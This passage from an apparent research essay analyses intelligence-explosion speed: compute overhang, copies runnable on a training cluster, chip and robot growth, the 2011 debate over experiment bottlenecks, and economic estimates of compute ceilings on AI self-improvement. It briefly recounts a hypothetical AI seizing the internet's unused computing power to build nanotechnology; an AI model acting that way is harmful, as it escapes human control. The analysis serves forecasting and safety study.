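So far, events look more like the easy-software case. Developers build their strongest models on the largest clusters they can get, as Sandberg expected of the first human-level AI if hardware was the obstacle. These clusters did not sit idle for twenty years waiting for a software breakthrough. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its records also show that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. By June 2025 the largest was a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. That site has since grown to roughly 700,000, at a capital cost of about $35 billion.

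The industry did have surplus factory capacity that it could use for AI. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the situation before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. The same chips were good at training language models, and the factories could easily switch to new designs. When demand came, the industry could therefore respond much faster than if it had needed to build new factories first. A vast stock of digital text was also available for training, and most office work already took place on computers, where an AI could do it.

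According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022 as a result, which is probably too high. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its AI Index that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 175 in four and a third years. The essay's own statement that capacity doubles every seven months implies nearly the same factor. Even the lower figure is far above the factor of four or five that a doubling every two years would have produced.

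A developer with a sudden breakthrough might also use other people's chips. The New Carlisle site has about 4% of the capacity that Stanford HAI counted, and Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories. Smaller developers use some of it, as do companies that run freely downloadable models and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. A much more capable AI could earn more on those chips than their current users do, so its owners could outbid those users.

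They would have to pay a high price, because little of this hardware is idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rental prices for four-year-old H100s, which used to fall as the chips aged, have recently risen steeply. Sandberg's overhang was computing power so cheap that nobody would miss it, whereas almost all of the many chips that exist in 2026 have a paying customer.

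This history also affects the policy advice people have drawn from the fork. Sandberg thought a late, sharp explosion was dangerous because societies would be unprepared, projects would have little time to make the AIs docile, and strong first-mover advantages would tempt them to neglect safety. He considered removing the software obstacles early, slowing Moore's law, and getting brain emulation to arrive first, but saw difficulties with each. Others later argued for building AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems always occupy most of the world's hardware and no backlog builds up. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that intelligence probably has thresholds. The transition from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but humans ended up with abilities of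 a different order. A gradual increase in hardware could likewise carry AI over a threshold and have sudden effects, even with no spare chips.

### How many copies one cluster can run

The easy-software case assumes that a computer just large enough to produce the first AI has no room to run a second. This turned out to be false for language models. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy, so the cluster that trained it can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. There is therefore a hardware overhang even when developers build an AI at the limit of what they can afford.

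A rough calculation shows how large this overhang is. Let N be the number of parameters in the model, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and let D be the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. A finished model only makes predictions, so producing a token takes about 2N operations. If training lasted T seconds, the cluster performed 6ND/T operations a second, and with the same effort it can produce

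tokens per second = (6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T

The model's size cancels out. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, can then produce about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough to run about 116,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arrived at a higher figure and expected the training hardware for a human-level language model to run millions of copies at once. Much of the gap could come from the speed one assumes. At six tokens a second, which is still faster than people talk, the cluster in the example would run nearly a million. More training data in the same 90 days also raises the number, because it takes a more powerful cluster. With 100 trillion tokens the result is about 770,000 copies at 50 tokens a second.

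All these figures rest on simplifications and are good to an order of magnitude at best. The formula assumes that a cluster is as efficient at producing text as it is at training. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that a chip's usefulness for running models depends on its memory and its links to other chips, as well as on how many operations it can perform per second. A chip that is waiting for data from memory does less arithmetic than the formula implies. Long documents and long chains of reasoning also add work that the 2N leaves out. It is also unclear how many copies would equal one human researcher, since a copy works day and night but may fail at tasks that a person finds easy.

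For a forecast of research, the most important simplification is that every chip in the cluster runs copies, which leaves none for serving customers, training the next model or testing ideas. Suppose the developers set aside half the cluster for experiments and run 58,000 copies on the other half, and that a useful test takes a thousandth of the computation of the original training run. Half the cluster can finish such a test in a little over four hours, or about 2,000 tests a year. If the copies share the tests equally, each gets one every 29 years.

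If a test needs only a millionth of the original computation, each copy can run about 35 a year, which is a reasonable number for a researcher. Whether the cluster works like an enormous research institute or leaves most copies waiting for computing time therefore depends on how small an experiment can be and still teach them something. People also dispute how far better thinking could reduce the number of tests needed. But 116,000 copies are certainly not equivalent to 116,000 researchers with the equipment that researchers in an AI company have today.

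### How fast more chips can arrive

A project that runs short of chips can try to get more. Sandberg expected an explosion in the easy-software case to grow at first "just" as fast as Moore's law or its successor, a pace that sounded slow in 2010. AI hardware has since grown much faster than that, partly because chips have improved and partly because companies have spent far more on them.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*,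 Li estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's index for agent capacity accounts for more than arithmetic speed.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that doubles every two years | For comparison | 1.4× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Juniewicz and You) | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
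| World AI computing capacity (Stanford HAI) | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Largest single data centre (Epoch AI) | Since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Capacity to run AI agents (Li) | One year, to 2026 | 4.6× |
| Computing power for training frontier language models (Epoch AI) | Since 2020 | 5× |

At the rate Li estimated, the 116,000 copies in the example would become more than half a million within a year without any improvement in the software. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many agents could run on the chips produced worldwide over two years. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, to work out how many top-end Nvidia chips could be made. They estimated that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They warned that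 data centre construction could delay the chips' use.

Growth on this scale would make even Sandberg's gradual explosion fairly abrupt, but it is unlikely to continue at this rate for long, partly because of the cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, companies have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their reserves to keep building.

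The spare factory capacity is also running out. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030. It also cites an analyst who forecast that AI would use more than half of all memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Once AI uses 69% of a factory's output, taking the rest from laptops and phones would increase AI's supply by only about 45%. After that, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as chips improve and new factories open.

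New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips in AI data centres, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can go up much faster when the chips are available. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, a site belonging to Elon Musk's AI company, went from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 200,000 in under six months. An AI that needed ten times as many chips might therefore buy or rent existing ones and house them within months, if it could pay, but it would wait years for factories that nobody had started to build.

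### AI and robots as builders

The construction times in the previous paragraph are for human workers and managers. Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to find ways around chip factories, but it might also build them faster. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, developed this idea in 2025 and called it an industrial explosion. AI would at first direct human workers, raising output before many robots existed. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots and the factories that produce them, so industry would grow through a feedback loop of its own.

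Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used standard data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He reasoned that labour limits growth today because a second factory needs a second workforce. With robots for workers, the limit would be how long machines take to produce equipment worth as much as themselves. If that takes a year, and nobody has to train or house workers, one set of factories could become two after a year and four after two years.

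An annual doubling would be extraordinary for an economy that now takes decades to double, but it would be a slowdown for AI chips, because the computing power sold each quarter is already growing 2.5-fold a year. That rate depends on taking factory capacity from other products and on better chip designs. An industrial explosion could keep the growth going after that capacity runs out, when it would otherwise be limited by how fast human crews build factories. It would help less in the first weeks or months of an intelligence explosion, when a sharp takeoff is supposed to happen.

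It also needs a large number of robots initially. In a study of how fast robot production could grow, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months in recent years. Averaged over all types of robot, the doubling time is about three years. Most components are easy to obtain, but a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year. At the recent growth rate, manufacturers would reach this limit in two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Still, half a million robots a year is a small workforce for rebuilding an industrial economy, and most of them would be doing work other than building chip factories. In the early years, the extra speed would have to come mainly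 from AI giving people better instructions.

Chip factories are also a hard case because a yearly doubling is an average over all of industry, and making a chip requires every machine in a long supply chain. Robots that halve construction time do not help much if the lithography machines take two years to arrive. AI might improve those machines too, but somebody has to build and test the new versions, and that kind of slow physical research held back earlier generations.

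Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* therefore starts from existing chips. It notes that sceptics often concentrate on hardware, and considers whether AI systems could build better chips fast enough. AI systems could instead find better network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding, and so become much more capable on the same machines without waiting for any factory. This is the modern version of Sandberg's late and sharp case, except that the hardware is already fully in use when the explosion begins.

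## The 2011 dispute over slow experiments

An AI that improves only its software does not have to wait for a factory, but it still has to test its ideas. Critics raised this problem before Chalmers published his paper. In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote a blog post against what he called "thinkism", the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In January 2011 Anders Sandberg asked a mailing list what would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, and he listed some possibilities. Within two months, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel published an answer to each one.

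### Thinkism and the complexity brake

Kelly (2008), in *Thinkism*, imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears in 2045 and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He was arguing against a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, solves protein folding, orders some proteins by post and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. Nobody can learn how cells age from the existing biology literature alone, because it lacks the necessary facts. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", at least days and often years, and a faster thinker cannot hurry a cell's metabolism. Researchers could simulate a cell at high speed, but they would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

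Kelly agreed that AI would speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly. He ruled out only instant discoveries. His examples were cancer, ageing, nuclear fusion and particle physics, and he wrote that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. None of these examples comes from AI research. A test of a new training method runs on a computer and finishes sooner on a faster one, but a faster computer doesn't make a cell grow faster. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea that an AI could quickly transform the world than against the idea that it could quickly improve itself.

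Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related complaint in *The Singularity Isn't Near* in October 2011. They called the tendency of research to get harder as it goes deeper the "complexity brake". Scientists need ever more specialised knowledge to describe a natural system and have to keep expanding their theories. Flashes of insight come unpredictably, during "slow grind-it-out lab work".

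This argument was mainly about step 1, the arrival of human-level AI. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen thought the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. He concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. Kurzweil expected the singularity, a tipping point after which machines would surpass all human capabilities, by that year.

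Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title the article parodied, and had cited only an essay from 2001. He also argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, so it cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed. This part of the dispute matters less now, because developers did not need to understand the brain in detail or copy one to build AI systems that carry out research tasks lasting days. The remark about laboratory work has held up better, but it concerned human scientists studying the brain and did not settle how much slow testing would hold back an AI already designing its successor.

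### Sandberg's seven factors

Sandberg had just attended a workshop on intelligence explosions, where he was struck by how confident the participants were. Some were sure that self-improvement would be fast compared with the time societies need to adapt, which would create a "winner takes all" situation. Others were sure it would be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. Sandberg listed seven possible limiting factors and asked which mattered most and how anyone could find out.

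In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) took the seven factors in turn. They assumed that somebody had already built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could understand its own design and compete with the best human researchers. They said the explosion starts when such a system "turns up for work" at an AGI laboratory. They counted it as an explosion if it leads to intelligence 100 or 1,000 times the human level, which they loosely described as making discoveries 100 or 1,000 times as fast.

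| Sandberg's factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | A working AGI would attract money even in a stagnant economy |
| Availability of investment | Companies would want to profit from it, and governments would race each other |
| Gathering empirical information | Better experimenters would find faster methods |
| Software complexity | The AGI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware |
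| Hardware demands | Scarce hardware would slow only the early stages |
| Bandwidth | Research splits into many separate problems, so AGIs would rarely wait for one another |
| Light-speed lags | Nerve signals are so slow that electronics could be 1,000 times faster before the lags mattered |

Loosemore and Goertzel's answers about money have held up well. When they wrote, investment in AGI was "noticeably weak", and they expected it to become enormous once a prototype looked promising.

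Sandberg had asked how fast an intelligence explosion would go, but Loosemore and Goertzel mostly addressed whether one would happen at all. They described his list as an opportunity for a "clear refutation" of the case against an explosion, and changed the phrase to "clear counterargument" in their 2012 book chapter. A factor that cannot prevent an explosion can still make it ten times slower, and whether there would be one winner or several, the choice Sandberg posed, depends on the speed.

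### The coincidence argument

Loosemore and Goertzel took seriously the objection that slow experiments could be a bottleneck. An AGI that wanted to run on faster hardware would need a hardware laboratory and new data. Some of the experiments might be slow, and several short parallel experiments may not replace one long one. But the experimenter's choice of method might cause some of the delay. A researcher studying how to make chips may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a cleverer one might get the same information from a few "micro-experiments". Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that nobody could fully work this out in advance.

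Loosemore and Goertzel thought they could resolve much of the uncertainty by noting that laboratories are short of good scientists, who are expensive and hard to find. If laboratories were also already running experiments as fast as physically possible, both limits would have taken effect at the same time, which they found implausible. They wrote that companies complain about the cost of research staff, but not that nature is too slow. They concluded that any limit on the speed of experiments is probably still some way off.

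This argument overlooks that thinking and waiting often happen one after the other, so their durations add up and the worst bottleneck is not the only one that matters. In the earlier example of a ten-week research cycle, the manager could complain about a shortage of staff every day and still lose three weeks to waiting for runs.

The argument also overlooks how laboratories spend money. Suppose a director has $10 million a year for scientists and instruments. If an extra dollar spent on instruments would produce more results than an extra dollar spent on scientists, she should buy more instruments and hire fewer people. She should stop when both dollars are equally useful, which economists write as

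(extra results from one more scientist) / (cost of a scientist) = (extra results from one more instrument) / (cost of an instrument)

At that point the laboratory is short of both. There is no coincidence, because the director has brought it about.

Now let a scientist cost $200,000 a year and an instrument $300,000, and compare two laboratories. In laboratory A every scientist needs an instrument and every instrument needs a scientist, so extra scientists without instruments achieve nothing. In laboratory B people can partly make up for missing instruments, and results are proportional to L^0.4 × K^0.6, where L is the number of scientists and K the number of instruments. A sensible director in either place hires 20 scientists for $4 million and buys 20 instruments for $6 million. Both directors will say that good scientists are expensive, and their accounts look the same. They get very different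 results from an abundance of AI scientists:

| Change | Results in laboratory A | Results in laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many scientists, same instruments | 1× | 1.3× |
| 1,000 times as many scientists, same instruments | 1× | 16× |
| 1,000 times as many scientists, free of charge, with the $4 million saved going to instruments | 1.7× | 22× |

The laboratories differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 in laboratory A and 1 in laboratory B. Published estimates for AI research disagree. A shortage of scientists today is compatible with either value, so it is weak evidence of what a thousand times more thinking would achieve. Even in laboratory B, the gain would be far less than a thousandfold.

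Real laboratories don't always spend their money well. Many close overnight, as Yudkowsky remarked in 2013, and an instrument left idle until morning is a sign that researchers are scarcer than equipment. Where that happens, Loosemore and Goertzel's reading of the shortage is right, and more researchers could get more out of the same equipment. But the gain is modest, because an instrument already used eight hours a day can do at most three times as much.

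Loosemore and Goertzel also made a coincidence argument about light-speed lags, which works better than the one about experiments. The brain is slow because it consists of cells. It would be odd if signals between the parts of an electronic version of the same design already took so long that they left no room for improvement. Evolution never selected between the two versions, so nothing would have brought their limits into line. Laboratory directors, by contrast, weigh scientists against equipment whenever they draw up a budget, which could bring the limits on thinking and experiments into line.

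### Better researchers and faster methods

Loosemore and Goertzel's strongest point still holds. The director in the example chooses among existing instruments and methods, but researchers also invent new ones. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that if the world doubled its number of scientists, some of the newcomers would find ways to experiment faster than anyone can now, which is surely true. The first human genome took an international project thirteen years to sequence, and a single machine can now sequence one in about a day.

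In the same example, a thousandfold speedup would cut the ten-week cycle to about 100 minutes. Even if thinking took no time, the three weeks of waiting would have to shrink 300-fold. Genome sequencing improved by more than that, but it took a decade or more, and it is one technique. Speeding up science as a whole a thousandfold would require comparable gains in nearly every technique that research depends on, including those that involve growing an animal or waiting for a patient to recover.

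*Think Twice* (2013), a later and more detailed reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run more of them in parallel, and choose more useful ones. Parallel experiments are already common in chemistry and medicine, where robots test large numbers of compounds at once. They help a great deal when researchers know in advance what they want to try, but much less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

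Choosing experiments better is the most interesting of the four, since a clever researcher might learn from ten experiments what others would need a thousand to discover. To show how little information a good mind needs, *Think Twice* describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. But they had seen pictures of Napoleon before, and nobody could have named him without having done so, however intelligent they were. A small new measurement can be very informative when it adds to a large store of old ones, so an AI might need far fewer experiments in a field with rich records than in one without them.

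Einstein's special relativity, another of its examples, has the same limitation. Loosemore and Goertzel also chose this example, imagining an AGI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, starts with high-school physics in the morning and invents relativity within a day. But Einstein could work at a desk because other physicists had spent decades measuring light and electromagnetism. When he later predicted how much the sun's gravity bends starlight, astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse to check.

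*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within about six years. It guesses that innovation was three or four times as fast as before the war. The guess is rough but useful, because governments were spending almost without limit and the best scientists were working together. The first reason it gives for the acceleration is increased military spending on research, which paid for equipment and factories as well as salaries.

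Soon after the 2011 essay appeared, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected, in the discussion under *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, that an AGI would have to invent micro-experiments and nanotechnology without having either to help. The first rounds of improvement would therefore go at roughly the speed of existing methods. Later rounds could still go faster, but rivals would have some time at the beginning, when they are likely to be closest to the leader.

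How many experiments an AI needs also depends on how well it understands itself. Loosemore and Goertzel considered self-understanding the one absolute prerequisite for an explosion. Peter Bishop, a professional futurist whose reply appears with their chapter, answered that people might build an AGI without understanding it, for instance as a massively parallel neural network, and that the AGI might not understand itself either. This description turned out to fit today's language models well. Their developers cannot tell by inspecting billions of parameters what a new training method will do, so they train a model and test it. A designer who must work this way needs more experiments than one who understands the design.

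### Falling back on faster hardware

Sandberg's fourth factor was software complexity, the possibility that even a very capable AGI would find its own software too hard to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel expected an AGI to be better at this than human programmers, partly because it could connect directly to programming tools. But they argued that even if the software proved too difficult, the AGI could develop faster hardware instead, and a thousandfold increase in clock speed would be enough for an explosion.

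This answer brings back the problem it was meant to avoid, because hardware research was their own example of work that might involve slow experiments. An AGI that cannot improve its software has to develop chips, and it can do that quickly only if it finds a way around slow experiments. The reply on software therefore depends on the reply on experiments, which depends on the coincidence argument and the hope for faster methods.

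Another LessWrong commenter thought the fallback was insufficient for a different reason. Chip design includes mathematical problems, such as finding the shortest route through many points, that have no known efficient exact method. If none exists, each improvement in hardware may help less with designing the next. The commenter already considered this barrier less serious than it had first seemed. It is probably a smaller obstacle than the experiments, because chip designers manage with good approximate solutions.

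Evidence from the chip industry suggests that increasing a single input does little to speed progress. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered how Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers had much faster or much slower computers. He expected very little change, perhaps a doubling every 17 or 19 months instead of every 18, because computing power was not what limited their work. His example is about computers rather than scientists, and an AGI would bring a far more valuable input than a faster computer. Still, chip development needs so many other inputs that a large increase in one may hardly affect the pace.

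Loosemore and Goertzel also pointed out that no known physical law limits experiments to anything near their current speed. That is a reason to think much faster methods are possible, but it doesn't show when anyone will have them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* examines physical limits on software, chip technology and chip production, and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches them. Clock speed, for example, had already stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, well short of what physics allows. Most later gains have come from chips that do more operations in parallel, which does little to reduce the time taken by serial steps.

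Loosemore and Goertzel's fifth factor was scarce hardware, and they distinguished two cases, much as Shulman and Sandberg had done. If the first AGI needed only modest hardware, the explosion would start at full speed. If it needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but not a million. As hardware became cheaper, more copies of the AGI would run and improve the hardware further, so scarcity would "only dampen the initial stages".

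This account covers the hardware needed to run copies of the AGI, but not the experiments those copies would run or the computing power those experiments would use. The closest it comes is in the reply on bandwidth, where Loosemore and Goertzel imagined AGIs sitting idle while they waited for a free channel to talk to one another. They called this "profoundly unlikely", since there would always be some other problem to work on. But AGIs might also have to wait for a free machine to test their ideas. Switching to another problem does not help much if that problem needs a test as well, and more copies make the queue longer.

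The essay ends with the claim that an AGI at 1,000 times the human level might produce the next thousand years of science and technology in one year. Kurzweil had made a similar claim in 2005, that a year would be like a millennium for scientists who thought a thousand times faster (quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*). Loosemore and Goertzel were more careful, and added in brackets "assuming that the speed of physical experimentation did not become a significant factor". They had argued that experiments would probably not be a serious limit, but their estimate of the effect assumes this disputed point.

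### A century-long explosion and no lone inventor

Loosemore and Goertzel's essay gives little support for a permanent lead, even if everything in it is right. They were willing to call it an explosion if AGI took a century to climb from the human level to 1,000 times that level. That is about ten doublings, one per decade, or 7% growth a year. At that rate, a project with a one-year lead would be 7% ahead. Bishop complained in his reply that they avoided defining an explosive rate, which was fair given how wide a range they allowed.

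They also discussed two faster cases. The first AGI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed an expensive, unusual supercomputer whose owners moved slowly, or two months if it used open-source software and ordinary hardware. At a constant pace, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take about 50 years in the slower case and 20 months in the faster one. A one-year lead would make an AGI 15% more intelligent than its rival in the slower case and 64 times as intelligent in the faster one. They considered the underlying processes much the same and thought the difference in speed would mainly affect how society experienced the explosion. But for Sandberg's question of whether there would be one winner or several, the difference in speed matters most.

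They also did not expect the first AGI to come from a single secretive project. They called this the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, after the millionaire who becomes Batman. They thought a lone inventor was unlikely to outpace whole teams working on similar systems, and a team probably could not keep such a long and difficult project secret. They expected various AGI projects around the world, with governments sparing no effort to finish "before the other side does". In their fastest case, the AGI runs on open-source software and ordinary computers, so a rival 64-fold behind could download the same program and buy the same machines.

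## Computing power for experiments: estimates and laboratory figures from 2025 and 2026

The coincidence argument of 2011 failed because a laboratory can be short of scientists both when extra thinking is useless without instruments and when it can partly replace them. Loosemore and Goertzel had no figures to distinguish the two cases. Since 2025, economists and AI companies have published some such figures for AI research, where the instruments are chips. These figures help assess whether a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, would stall for lack of experiments.

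### A ceiling on the pace of research

Both kinds of laboratory are special cases of one formula. Let K be research compute, L cognitive labour and Y the pace of software progress, each measured as a multiple of today's level. Then

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Today K and L are both 1, so Y is also 1. The number a is the weight of compute. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, a is also the share of that budget now spent on compute. The number r measures how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). The elasticity is 1 when r = 0, and it approaches 0 as r falls towards minus infinity.

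Suppose the AI workforce grows without limit while the stock of chips stays the same. If r is negative, L^r is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero. With K at 1, the pace then approaches a ceiling of a^(1/r), no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they think. If r is zero or positive, there is no ceiling. The table shows the pace of progress when a is 0.5.

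| r | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row applies Amdahl's law to a research cycle in which half the time is spent waiting. In the rows above it, better thinking can make up for some of the missing experiments, so the maximum speedup is higher.

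### Epoch AI's objection

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a co-author of *Rebooting the Singularity*, examined the case for a low ceiling that Epoch AI had made in a blog post. If thinking and experiments are complements (r is negative), software progress can accelerate only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of r for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where complements are common. In 2014 the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes r about −0.4. Epoch AI thought this was already enough to end a software explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

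Davidson wasn't sure where the last figure came from. In his reconstruction, r = −0.4 limits progress to about six times today's pace. The pace then has to fall, because each new idea takes more experiments than the last, the stock of chips is fixed, and researchers can't use the chips any more efficiently.

The ceiling alone does not support Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, so a year at 5.7 times the present pace would make software about 500 times as efficient. The gain would be less than tenfold only if ideas became harder to find very quickly, or if the workforce grew too slowly to get near the ceiling.

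### Davidson's replies

Davidson heard that economists' estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of about 2 to 100. He expected r to be closer to zero for AI research.

Davidson began with general doubts about the estimates, which mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that companies that gain many workers eventually invent production methods that make better use of them. Davidson thought fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research like this in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of 6, but they apply equally to a ceiling of 1,000, since nobody has observed a research field with a thousand times more thinkers per machine.

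Another reply is that making workers smarter differs from adding more of them. Manufacturing data show what happens when a factory hires more people, but not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. If that is right, r can't be as low as −0.4 with a at 0.5, because a change well within the human range would already exceed the ceiling those values imply. But the survey was small, and its respondents were guessing about a hypothetical company.

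He also objected that the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs would then grow during a software explosion, raising the ceiling.

A sceptic can answer that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which are test runs close in size to the largest models of the day. If each takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however good its algorithms are. Davidson replied that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller tests. He added that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs had grown much faster than the supply of chips. Progress in algorithms did not slow over that period, as it should have if such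 experiments were the bottleneck.

Later work by Epoch AI weakens the historical part of this reply. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of scale-dependent innovations, which are changes to algorithms that help more as training compute increases. As training runs grew, existing innovations of this kind became more valuable, and this was counted as progress in algorithms. With a fixed stock of chips, this source of progress would end. Epoch AI also thought that better data might account for most software progress. However, it found that some earlier analyses had underestimated software progress, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely.

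Davidson also argued that the formula describes a process limited by its weakest part, while AI research offers several routes to better systems. Developers might get far with small experiments, better-designed experiments, scaffolding, or AI systems that generate training data for their successors. An explosion requires only one route that doesn't run short of compute. Nobody knows how far any of these routes leads, and scaffolding, the quickest to improve, still depends on the model inside it.

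Finally, he judged a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concluded that r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He had talked to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as optimising every layer of the software and stopping unpromising experiments early. His conclusion depends mainly on this judgement, but the height of the ceiling is what he and Epoch AI disagree about, and he granted that a sceptic could accept a low one. His choice of a also matters. If compute takes two thirds of the research budget instead of half, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at r = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at r = −0.4.

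Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40%. He defined the explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, in less than a year and without more hardware. At a threefold gain a year, software would take ten and a half years to improve that much, so it would have to average more than ten times today's pace. According to the table, that is impossible at r = −0.4 and requires about 1,000 times today's cognitive labour at r = −0.2, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find or experiments needing less compute. A hundredfold gain in a year would require only about four times today's pace, which is within reach even at r = −0.4, but it would not meet Davidson's definition.

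### Four companies and two answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the figure from manufacturing with one from AI companies. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, starts with a model in which the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here F is research effort, which combines compute and labour as in the production function, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is above 1 if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better and below 1 if they get harder. As in the earlier growth model, λ allows for duplicated effort. Once AIs can do the research, better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers.

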